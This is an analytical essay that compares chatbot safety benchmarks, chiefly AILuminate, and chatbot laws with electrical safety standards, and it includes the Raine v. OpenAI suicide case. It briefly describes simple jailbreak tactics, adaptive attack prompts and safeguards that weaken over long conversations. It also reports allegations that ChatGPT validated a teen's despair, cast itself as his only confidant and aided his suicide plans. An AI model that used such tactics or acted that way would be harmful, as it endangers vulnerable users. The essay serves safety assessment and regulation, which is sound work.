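- A **typical** user has no harmful intent but may ask about something that leads to an unsafe answer.
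- A **malicious** user wants to harm others but knows little about how to do it or how to get past a model's safeguards.
- A **vulnerable** user is at risk of harming themselves and is equally inexperienced. Version 0.5 considered only suicide and self-harm here.

Version 1.0 replaced these with two personas. A naive user asks for hazardous content directly, while a knowledgeable one uses simple tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Either may be malicious or vulnerable. Neither persona is an expert who keeps adapting an attack to the chatbot's replies.

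The benchmark therefore dropped the typical user, and with it a possible test for excessive caution. Version 0.5 had harmless prompts that could have shown whether a chatbot refused reasonable questions, but MLCommons lacked the resources to assess the refusals.

IEC 62368-1 classifies people by how well they can protect themselves, so a skilled person may need fewer safeguards. With AILuminate's new personas, a knowledgeable user is a harder test, because the personas classify people by how well they can get past the safeguards.

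AILuminate combines malicious and vulnerable users, which hides a difference in what they need. A flat refusal may be right for someone planning an assault, but it could leave a suicidal person without help. AILuminate accepts a refusal in both cases and does not give separate grades for different types of user. Other proposals for chatbots divide users by vulnerability.

### Grades compared with energy classes

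An energy class describes a source before anyone adds a safeguard, so the mains side of a laptop adapter is ES3 no matter how well the designer insulates it. An AILuminate grade instead describes the finished system, including any filters, so a better filter can raise the grade.

Unlike energy classes, which measure severity, AILuminate grades measure how often a chatbot gives violating answers. If one chatbot's only violating answers were 60 about nerve gas and another's were 60 about pirated films, each would score 0.5% on the 12,000 official prompts and get the same overall grade. The grades for individual hazards would show where each chatbot failed, but not that nerve gas is more dangerous. AILuminate's categories are therefore closer to the kinds of energy in IEC 62368-1, such as electricity, heat and motion, than to the standard's classes 1, 2 and 3.

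The ES1 voltage limit comes from research on the human body, so a DC source at 60 volts is ES1 whatever other manufacturers sell. Most AILuminate grades, by contrast, depend on how other models perform. MLCommons' question-and-answer page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes Good as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one. Calling it the minimum acceptable level treats the performance of two small open models as a measure of tolerable risk, but Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by the values of society.

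Even at the fixed limit for Excellent, 0.1%, a chatbot that receives ten million hazardous prompts would give 10,000 violating answers. An adapter that exposed its user to mains voltage once in a thousand uses would fail IEC 62368-1.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because a violating answer does not necessarily injure anyone. If one in 1,000 of those answers led to an injury, ten people would be hurt, and if one in ten did, 1,000 would be. AILuminate does not measure what proportion of violating answers lead to injuries. A chatbot might also violate the rules more or less often with real prompts than with MLCommons' artificial ones.

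A committee could still use AILuminate's method in a hazard-based standard. It would first have to assign a severity class to each category, or to each type of answer within it. It could then test the chatbot with its filter switched off, which would resemble a single fault condition. Mistral Large's results already show the effect of one such safeguard. However, a model without a filter still has the protection of its training.

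MLCommons treats an updated chatbot as a different system if the update affects how it produces its answers, even if only a setting or a hidden instruction changed. Companies must present the new system as untested, so they cannot advertise the old grade for it.

### Objections and the makers' replies

Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator mistakes the largest source of error they have observed, and the uncertainty can span more than one grade. They argue that false alarms affect grades much less because the reference system faces the same ones. MLCommons adds that the test has enough prompts to limit the effect of wrong judgments.

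These replies are only partly convincing. More prompts average out random mistakes but not a consistent tendency to raise false alarms. Suppose the evaluators wrongly flag 2% of safe answers and miss no violations. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.2% would score about 2.2%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% would score about 3%. The ratio of the chatbot's score to the reference's would rise from 0.2 to 0.74, and the chatbot would get Good instead of Very Good. A chatbot with no violations would score 2% and could not get Excellent, because that grade does not depend on the reference.

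The number of prompts also limits what the grades for individual hazards can show. If a chatbot gives no violating answers to 1,000 prompts, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which is three times the limit for Excellent.

AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time, although safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Version 0.5's designers accepted that longer conversations would be more realistic but chose single prompts because they are easier to check automatically. In a longer test, the second message has to respond to the chatbot's first answer, so every conversation takes a different course. MLCommons plans to test longer conversations in future versions.

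*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, shows that chatbots can be tested for psychological and social effects that AILuminate leaves out. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and used a language model to judge the results. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed (κ = 0.667). The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. Because the users were simulated, these results cannot show whether a real person would come to harm.

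**Persistent attackers.** Testing with a fixed list of prompts also understates how many violating answers someone could get by repeatedly trying. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that adapted its prompts to the model being tested. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an expert attacker would get many more violating answers than the benchmark does, and say that future versions will include more advanced prompts.

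A chatbot that refused every request would be useless but could still get the highest grade. MLCommons acknowledges this but believes such a system would be an outlier. It seems more likely that a company would make its chatbot refuse more questions about medicine or suicide to improve its grade. MLCommons discourages companies from tuning their systems to refuse the test's topics and may exclude those that do.

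Employees of AI companies helped design the test, which raises concerns about conflicts of interest. MLCommons replies that the process was open, that outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation. However, the process did not include a public comment period, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms.

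The designers of version 0.5 reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, over 50 safety datasets and the community guidelines of more than ten technology companies, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They gave priority to subjects that are widely illegal or pose heightened risks to society or individuals. Their sources included much of what online platforms already prohibit, but no systematic record of injuries caused by chatbot answers. They said that reliable data on harm from AI did not exist.

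Ghosh and colleagues answer this objection by describing the taxonomy as a way to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm. They want it to give companies and regulators a common language. That is reasonable for a content test but not enough for a severity scale. MLCommons has taken a small step towards such a scale for suicide and self-harm. It commissioned Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford, to have psychiatric experts identify unacceptable answers that ordinary annotators might miss. Brainstorm also developed a method that accounts for how suicidal the user appears to be, which MLCommons may adopt in a future version.

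## User classes for companion and medical chatbots

IEC 62368-1 can require fewer safeguards for skilled people because ordinary people rarely have access to the parts that skilled people work on. Opening an adapter takes a tool, and a server may be kept in a locked room. A chatbot usually gives everyone the same text box, so a pharmacist, a lonely adult and a twelve-year-old can all type the same question. The company often knows nothing about them beyond what they claim.

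Some American states have begun to deal with this problem. California and Colorado require extra protection for children who use chatbots, and Utah is running a trial in which doctors check an AI's prescriptions.

### Children and adults under California's laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, a law firm's summary, describes these chatbots as AI systems that simulate human-like relationships. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also keep sexual content away from them and remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI, as TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots* reports. The Office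 of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) adds that operators must post a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors.

The three-hourly reminders depend on what the company knows about a user's age, which gives it little reason to find out. The governor signed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It builds on a ballot initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. It determines age by requesting an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. Protecting everyone resembles IEC 62368-1's default of treating people as ordinary persons.

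Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, but it does not delay the deletion to match. Most California laws take effect on 1 January, so children may lose the three-hourly reminders six months before the new protections start.

The table sorts the main duties of a company that admits children by the type of safeguard they most resemble.

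| Duty under SB 1119 | Closest type of safeguard | Can a parent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check users' ages | Installation safeguard, like a locked room | No |
| Turn off push notifications and the memory of past conversations by default | Inherently safe design | Yes |
| Limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day by default | Equipment safeguard, like a thermal cut-out | Yes |
| Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest or encouraging self-harm | Inherently safe design (training) and equipment safeguard (filters) | No |
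| Refer children at risk of suicide to a crisis service and, if the threat is imminent, alert a parent or help the child connect to a helpline | Supplementary safeguard | No |
| Remind children how long they have been using the chatbot and that it is an AI | Instructional safeguard | No |

In IEC 62368-1, instruction can replace a safeguard against pain but not one against injury. SB 1119 gives parents a roughly similar power. They can turn the chatbot's memory back on or lift the time limits, but they cannot switch off the crisis protocol. The match is not exact, since parents also cannot allow something as mild as excessive flattery.

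A parent also may not be a skilled person, and may know less about chatbots than the child does. SB 1119 partly addresses this by requiring companies to promote their parental controls. By 2028, and every two years after that, companies must also test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. A child with no linked parent account keeps the default settings. But the law does not specify how companies should check that a linked account belongs to a parent, so an older friend might be able to lift the limits.

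The time limits are much stricter than SB 243's reminders because they end a session after one hour, while the first reminder comes after three. But the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots could talk for six hours a day.

A safeguard against the 14 kinds of behaviour must be able to interpret meaning. Testers found several of these behaviours in AI toys, such as discouraging a child from taking a break. The law requires "reasonable measures" but sets no success rate, so two companies with very different filters could both believe they comply.

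### Who decides which harms matter

SB 1119 leaves the risk assessment to the company, the second of the two options in Guide 51. The company must assess a chatbot before releasing it, and again before any update that materially changes how it works. It must cite the benchmarks it consulted. If it relied only on public ones, such as AILuminate, it must explain why it ran no other tests, even if the chatbot got a good grade.

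The assessment covers physical and financial harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It covers psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable in a "reasonable child". This sets a minimum threshold for psychological harm, which BS 8611 does not, although the law does not define "severe". The definition may exclude an unusually vulnerable child, just as ITU's flashing limits do not protect extremely sensitive television viewers.

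Starting in 2029, independent auditors must check companies' compliance. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so one of them could offer children a companion chatbot for years before it needed an independent audit of its safeguards.

Colorado's law, HB 26-1263, covers more than companion chatbots. From 1 January 2027, it applies to publicly accessible AI that primarily simulates human conversation, with exceptions for developer tools, shopping assistants and some narrowly focused chatbots (BillTrack50, 2026). Companies must estimate users' ages and may not offer points or rewards to known minors for using the chatbot more (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Removing these rewards is inherently safe design. Companies must also take technically feasible measures against statements that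 simulate emotional dependence, which again requires software that can interpret meaning. The official summary lists no time limits.

Colorado will make more information public than California. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) explains that companies must report to the state every year from July 2027 and that the state must publish the reports. In California, companies publish a summary of each audit, but a full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

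Both states divide users into minors and everyone else, with no separate class for vulnerable adults. A severely depressed 30-year-old therefore gets the same protection as any other adult, mainly the disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and the protocol for suicidal users. Users lose the protections for minors when they turn 18, whatever their state of mind.

### General chatbots and medical advice

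ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard for 2026. According to Health Tech World's *AI chatbot risks top health tech hazard report* (2026), ECRI based its ranking on member surveys, literature reviews, device tests and investigations of safety incidents. ECRI's Rob Schluth points out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are not medical devices and were not designed for clinical use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, thinks the risk is that chatbots' confident, helpful tone leads people to rely on them uncritically, not that chatbots have suddenly become dangerous.

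The *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, cite a 2025 case in which a chatbot recommended replacing table salt with sodium bromide. The user followed this advice for a long time and ended up in hospital.

A pharmacist would probably have recognised the danger, so expertise could have been a safeguard. But ECRI is also concerned about clinicians, who may ask a chatbot about treatments or use it to draft notes. A wrong dose in a fluent summary can look just like a correct one, so clinicians may need protection too, just as a technician needs protection from a hidden charge in an adapter.

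If a company does not intend its chatbot for medical care, asking it about a symptom is what Guide 51 calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the company should include it in a risk assessment. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat children, unless the chatbot is built for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. Colorado's rule lets a chatbot answer but prohibits the company from presenting its answers as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals.

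### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. An adult patient proves their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The AI can then choose only from a list of approved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

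Restricting the AI to a short list of treatments is an example of inherently safe design. The AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, however persuasively a patient asks, because the drug is not on the list. A patient who conceals an allergy might still get an unsuitable cream, but the list limits how much harm a mistake can do. A general chatbot has no such limit on what it can recommend.

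*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) describes a similar technique for ordinary chatbots, in which a system can answer specific high-stakes questions with preapproved responses and leave the rest to a language model. This would work for questions the company has anticipated, but only if the chatbot recognises them, and a worried user may describe a symptom in an unexpected way.

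The second safeguard in Utah is physician review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports three stages of review. Accounts of the details differ, so the table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's news report with the company's description, quoted in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026).

| Stage | Patients | News report | Company's description |
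|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | A physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review a sample every week | A physician reviews a 10% sample every month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

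The patient counts as an ordinary person at every stage, but how closely a skilled person supervises the AI changes. In the first stage, the physician stands between the AI and the patient, as insulation stands between a live wire and a hand. From the second stage on, a patient may start the treatment before anyone checks it. Review then works like the control loop in dynamic HBSE, and detection time is longer with weekly review than with daily review. A week's delay may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that could stop someone's breathing.

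To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Unlike an AILuminate grade, these targets cover both how often the AI is wrong and how badly patients are hurt.

The patient samples are small, however. Even if physicians disagreed with 7% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. If no serious adverse events occurred among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, or 0.6% if none occurred among 500.

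Sampling in the third stage could also miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 300 prescriptions a month and one in 200 is wrong. A random sample of 30 would have only about a 14% chance of including a mistake. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient whose acne doesn't improve may not report anything.

Utah also has a pilot, run by the company Doctronic, for renewing existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% after that. Counting each class separately makes sense because success with one type of drug is little evidence of success with another. Still, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

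The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits only the service Nolla proposed, and it bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla can warn patients, but it cannot use the warning to make them responsible for its mistakes. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device under federal law and whether it needed federal review before launch.

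### Singapore's info card and the limits of warnings

Most chatbots have no doctor checking their answers, so their users have to rely more on warnings. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026) reports that Singapore introduced voluntary guidelines for a Chatbot Info Card in July 2026. The minister Josephine Teo compared the card to a medicine label. The card should explain what the chatbot can do, how safe and reliable it is, how the company uses people's data and how to report a problem.

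IMDA wants each of these parts to contain at least one statement that users can act on, such as a warning to verify answers before making an important decision. A general assurance like "We take safety seriously" does not count. The company should show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot, and update the card when a new model or filter significantly changes the chatbot's behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*, Google, Meta and several large Singaporean companies plan to publish cards within a year.

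An info card for a chatbot can't be as specific as a medicine label. A medicine is the same in every packet, and its label can state a maximum dose. An info card can warn that a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, but it can't identify which answers are wrong. IMDA also thinks universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much between chatbots. It asks companies to publish their own safety commitments, so the public can hold each company to them even without a common limit.

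Under Guide 51, a warning cannot replace safe design or guards. IMDA's guidelines are compatible with this, since they hold companies responsible for assessing and reducing risks before release. But the guidelines are voluntary, so a company could publish a card and do little else.

New York City relied on a warning in this way. Stanley and Lettie describe how the city launched a chatbot that gave answers contradicting its own policies. Some of the answers could have led people to break the law. The city described the launch as a period of testing and added a disclaimer to the website, which did not make the answers more accurate.

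After its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, Air Canada similarly argued that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal replied that customers could not be expected to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

Users may well ignore a warning. IMDA observes that consumers rarely read terms of service and privacy policies, and they may not read a shorter card either. IMDA chose the card's contents after interviewing local chatbot users about what they wanted to know. Those interviews can show which information people value, but not whether reading it makes them check an answer. California's tests of safety features have a similar limitation, because a child may find and understand a reminder and then ignore it.

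A committee could test a warning as it would test any other safeguard. Researchers could give two groups the same harmless but wrong answer, show the warning to only one group, and count how many people in each group rely on the answer. If 40% did so without the warning and 30% with it, the warning would have prevented a quarter of the mistakes. That reduction might be enough if the chatbot gave the wrong museum opening time, but not if it recommended a dangerous dose of a drug.

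Warnings may help the most vulnerable users least. Someone who is emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot may already know that it is an AI, so a reminder may not protect them. Users who do not know they are vulnerable, like viewers who do not know they are photosensitive, may not realise that a warning is meant for them.

### False claims about age and expertise

One objection to user classes is that people can lie, as AILuminate's knowledgeable users do. If a chatbot removed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a doctor, attackers would make that claim.

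A chatbot can still accept claims that increase protection. If an adult falsely claims to be 13, the main drawback is a more restricted chatbot. The company needs evidence only when a claim would remove a safeguard, as when a child claims to be an adult or a layperson claims to be a doctor.

That evidence can be imperfect, as age checks show. California's law relies on an age bracket that is no more accurate than the age recorded by the operating system or app store, and a child who borrows a parent's phone may appear to be an adult. Colorado requires companies to estimate ages by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. Neither SB 1119 nor Colorado's official summary specifies a maximum error rate.

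Such a limit would involve a trade-off between missing children and restricting adults. Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 children, and its age check classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would treat 5,000 children as adults and 45,000 adults as children. A stricter check that caught 99% of the children but recognised only 80% of the adults would let through 1,000 children and restrict 180,000 adults.

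How many children an age check can acceptably misclassify as adults depends on what the adult version offers. Misclassifying 5,000 may be acceptable if that version only flatters people more, but even 1,000 may be too many if it offers explicit sexual role play. Companies can make these errors less dangerous by keeping the most important safeguards in the adult version, just as the wires in an equipment room should be insulated in case a child opens the door.

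Defenders of user classes can reply that the company does not have to judge expertise by what someone types. It could link an account to a professional licence, or let a hospital give accounts only to its clinicians. The hospital's login would then restrict access as the locked equipment room does.

SB 1119 exempts chatbots that employers provide only to their staff, and companion chatbots that colleges provide only for educational use. Singapore's guidelines also leave out chatbots for internal use, but none of these exemptions requires anyone to be trained. A hospital receptionist may have a staff login but know no more about drug doses than a member of the public. To create a class of skilled users, the hospital would have to assign accounts by qualification and prevent people from sharing them.

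A verified expert counts as skilled only for some hazards. A cardiologist may know little about psychiatric drugs, so a chatbot standard would have to assign classes by subject as well as by person. Medical knowledge also does not protect anyone from loneliness or suicidal thoughts. A nurse may need precise information about overdoses to treat a patient, but the same information could be especially dangerous to a nurse in crisis. Safeguards against self-harm should therefore stay in place for every class of user, even if a hospital's version of the chatbot answers more questions about drugs.

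## A long conversation about suicide analysed step by step

AILuminate tests one prompt and one reply at a time. A person in a suicidal crisis may talk to the same assistant every day for months, and a reply that would be harmless in the first week can be dangerous in the tenth. A case of this kind against OpenAI is before a court in San Francisco, and the company has since published figures on how well its safeguards work in long conversations.

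### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, according to Tech Justice Law Project (2025), co-counsel for the family.

The family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and gradually became psychologically dependent on it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the complaint covers seven months of conversations, which moved from schoolwork to his mental distress. The family also alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, and that it helped him plan his death.

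Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports two counts from the complaint: OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The second count does not show how many replies were harmful, because a reply recommending a crisis line may also mention suicide. The first count relates to the family's allegation, reported by Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The family later alleged that OpenAI had intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards before Adam's death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

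OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give a dangerous reply in between.

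In January 2026, a judge coordinated 13 cases, including the Raine case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows the families still in court on 1 December 2026, so their accounts remain allegations. OpenAI cautions in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

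### How many conversations are at risk

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

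Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, but ChatGPT has grown. If the share has stayed the same, the number would have been 1.35 million people a week in February 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and 1.5 million in September 2026, when it had a billion. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result considerably. The estimate counts people who showed signs of risk, whether or not they came to harm or ChatGPT made them worse.

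### Source, transfer and person

The three-block model can describe such a conversation, with some strain.

| Block | Laptop adapter | Conversation about suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mains voltage | A reply that deepens despair, encourages suicide or gives practical help with it |
| Transfer | Current passes through the skin | The user reads the reply, believes it and acts on it, perhaps weeks later |
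| Body part | A hand | A person whose vulnerability changes from day to day |

A sentence harms a reader only through their beliefs and decisions, unlike an electric current, which passes through a hand whatever the person thinks. This gives a parent, friend or doctor who knows about the danger time to intervene after the person reads a harmful reply. In HBSE terms, they act as a safeguard outside the product.

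A reply could therefore be dangerous without mentioning suicide. If a chatbot encourages someone to hide their feelings from their family, it removes a safeguard, much as a technician does by taking the case off an adapter. The Raines allege that ChatGPT presented itself as Adam's only confidant, which would be a hazard of this kind. A filter that checks for suicide instructions or encouragement of suicide would miss it.

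OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts concerns the third block. Those thoughts may or may not affect the company's legal liability, but they do not remove the need for safeguards. Guide 51 tells committees to consider vulnerable consumers, and a company with a billion weekly users can be certain that some of them are already suicidal.

The engineers' model for fire may fit better than their model for injury. In a fire, most of the energy comes from the material that burns, and the electrical fault only ignites it. Similarly, a person's distress may begin long before they open the app, and a reply can make it worse without being its main cause. Engineers can reduce the risk of fire by limiting the power or by using materials that do not burn easily. A chatbot company can likewise prevent harmful replies, and it can help the person reach care that makes them less vulnerable.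 The injury model lacks this second option, because an adapter's designer cannot make the user's hand more resistant to current.

### Classes for three replies

Suppose a committee adopted the scale for psychological harm suggested for toys, which runs from no distress (class 1) through passing distress (class 2) to lasting harm (class 3). It might try to classify three kinds of reply:

- **General information:** a factual answer to a health question.
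- **Validation of despair:** agreement that the user's situation is hopeless and will not improve.
- **Practical encouragement:** support for a plan to die, or help with carrying it out.

The classes in the next table are hypothetical. They show how the same reply could move up the scale depending on what the user has already told the chatbot.

| Reply | User has asked for help with an essay on a novel | User has mentioned feeling low | User has described a plan to die |
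|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3, depending on whether it could help the plan |
| Validation of despair | 1, if it describes a character | 2 | 3 |
| Practical encouragement | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the bottom row stays the same, because writing an essay never requires practical encouragement to die. The other two rows depend on earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) similarly observes that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after signs of distress.

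The columns describe what the user has disclosed, which may not be true. Someone with a suicide plan might say they are writing an essay, and someone who feels low might not mention it. A user in danger can also sound cheerful. OpenAI's example is a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. In August 2025, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it.

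Validation is the hardest kind of reply to classify because acknowledging someone's pain may help them keep talking, while agreeing that it will never end may deepen their despair. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* quotes the Raines' claim that ChatGPT worked as designed, "to continually encourage and validate" whatever Adam expressed. If they are right, a feature that belongs in class 1 for most users reached class 3 for Adam.

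Experts may not agree on the boundary either. OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress as desirable or undesirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they had rated half the replies desirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and κ would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

A committee could avoid most of these disputes by classifying the whole chatbot as class 3, much as a manufacturer may do with an energy source it has not measured. A general assistant can produce a class 3 reply, and anyone may be using it, so the committee could require two safeguards in every conversation. This would settle the number of safeguards but not when they should act. A filter would still have to distinguish a sentence about hopelessness that belongs to a character in a novel from one that is the chatbot's answer to a person in crisis.

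### Safeguards in Guide 51's order

The table sorts ChatGPT's main safeguards by Guide 51's prescribed order of steps for reducing risk. Human escalation has no step of its own, so it comes last.

| Step | Safeguards in ChatGPT | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Training to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy | Can degrade in long conversations |
| Guards and protective devices | Filters that block violating replies, transfer to a more consistent model | Can underestimate how serious a message is |
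| Information for users | Crisis line referrals, reminders to take a break | The user can ignore them |
| Human escalation | Alerts to parents, planned alerts to an adult's trusted contact | May come too late or breach the user's privacy |

Training is the closest thing to inherently safe design, since it changes the product itself. But Guide 51 ranks such design first because it remains reliable over time, which training does not. OpenAI reports that its model's training can weaken during a conversation, whereas the output of a 20-volt adapter does not drift towards 230 volts with use. An engineer should therefore treat training as a guard that can fail.

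Limiting the conversation would be a firmer form of inherently safe design. A company could end sessions after an hour or start each one without any memory of the last. Forgetting past conversations might reduce attachment, and it would stop one long exchange from weakening the effect of the model's training. But the chatbot would also have no record that the user had described a suicide plan the day before. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern.

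OpenAI's guards include filters that automatically block replies, with stronger protection for minors. OpenAI found that the filters had sometimes wrongly let content through, usually because they rated its severity too low, and said it was adjusting their thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI also began routing some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows its safety rules more consistently.

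The alleged failure in the Raine case happened after detection. If OpenAI's monitoring flagged Adam's messages and nothing followed, the system could detect the danger but had no way to interrupt it. A laboratory that tested only how many messages the system flagged would have scored it well, so a test would have to check what happens to the conversation after each flag.

Crisis referrals count as information for users. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to the 988 suicide and crisis line in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom. OpenAI has also made break reminders more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. Guide 51 ranks information low because it is considered less reliable than other measures. But a referral that someone follows can lead to treatment, so it could help them more than any filter.

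Escalating a conversation to a human resembles an emergency stop, which Guide 51 calls a complementary measure. The guide also lists supervision as an example of a way to reduce risk. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to receive alerts, and in February 2026 the company announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact.

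If 1.5 million users a week showed signs of possible suicidal intent and each case took five minutes to review, the company would need about 3,600 reviewers working 35 hours a week. False alarms from its filters would increase that number. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

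### When two filters miss the same conversation

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose a million conversations each contain a dangerous reply, and two filters check every conversation. Each filter misses 5% of them. If the filters' mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the conversations, which is 2,500. If they always make the same mistakes, the second filter catches nothing the first one missed, and both miss 50,000.

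Real filters are likely to fall between these extremes. If each filter misses a share *p* of the dangerous replies and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*P* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Conversations that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 7,250 |
| 0.3 | 16,750 |
| 0.5 | 26,250 |
| 1 | 50,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the number of dangerous replies that get through. It can arise without any shared code or training data, simply because some conversations are harder than others. Suppose 900,000 of the conversations are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while 100,000 are hard and each filter misses 41%. Each filter still misses 50,000 in total, or 5%. Within each group, the filters' mistakes are independent:

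- Among the easy conversations, both filters miss 900,000 × 0.01² = 90.
- Among the hard ones, both miss 100,000 × 0.41² = 16,810.

The total is 16,900 conversations, nearly seven times the figure from the simple calculation that treats the filters as independent. Almost all of them are hard conversations, which might be long ones where the danger emerges gradually and no single message looks alarming.

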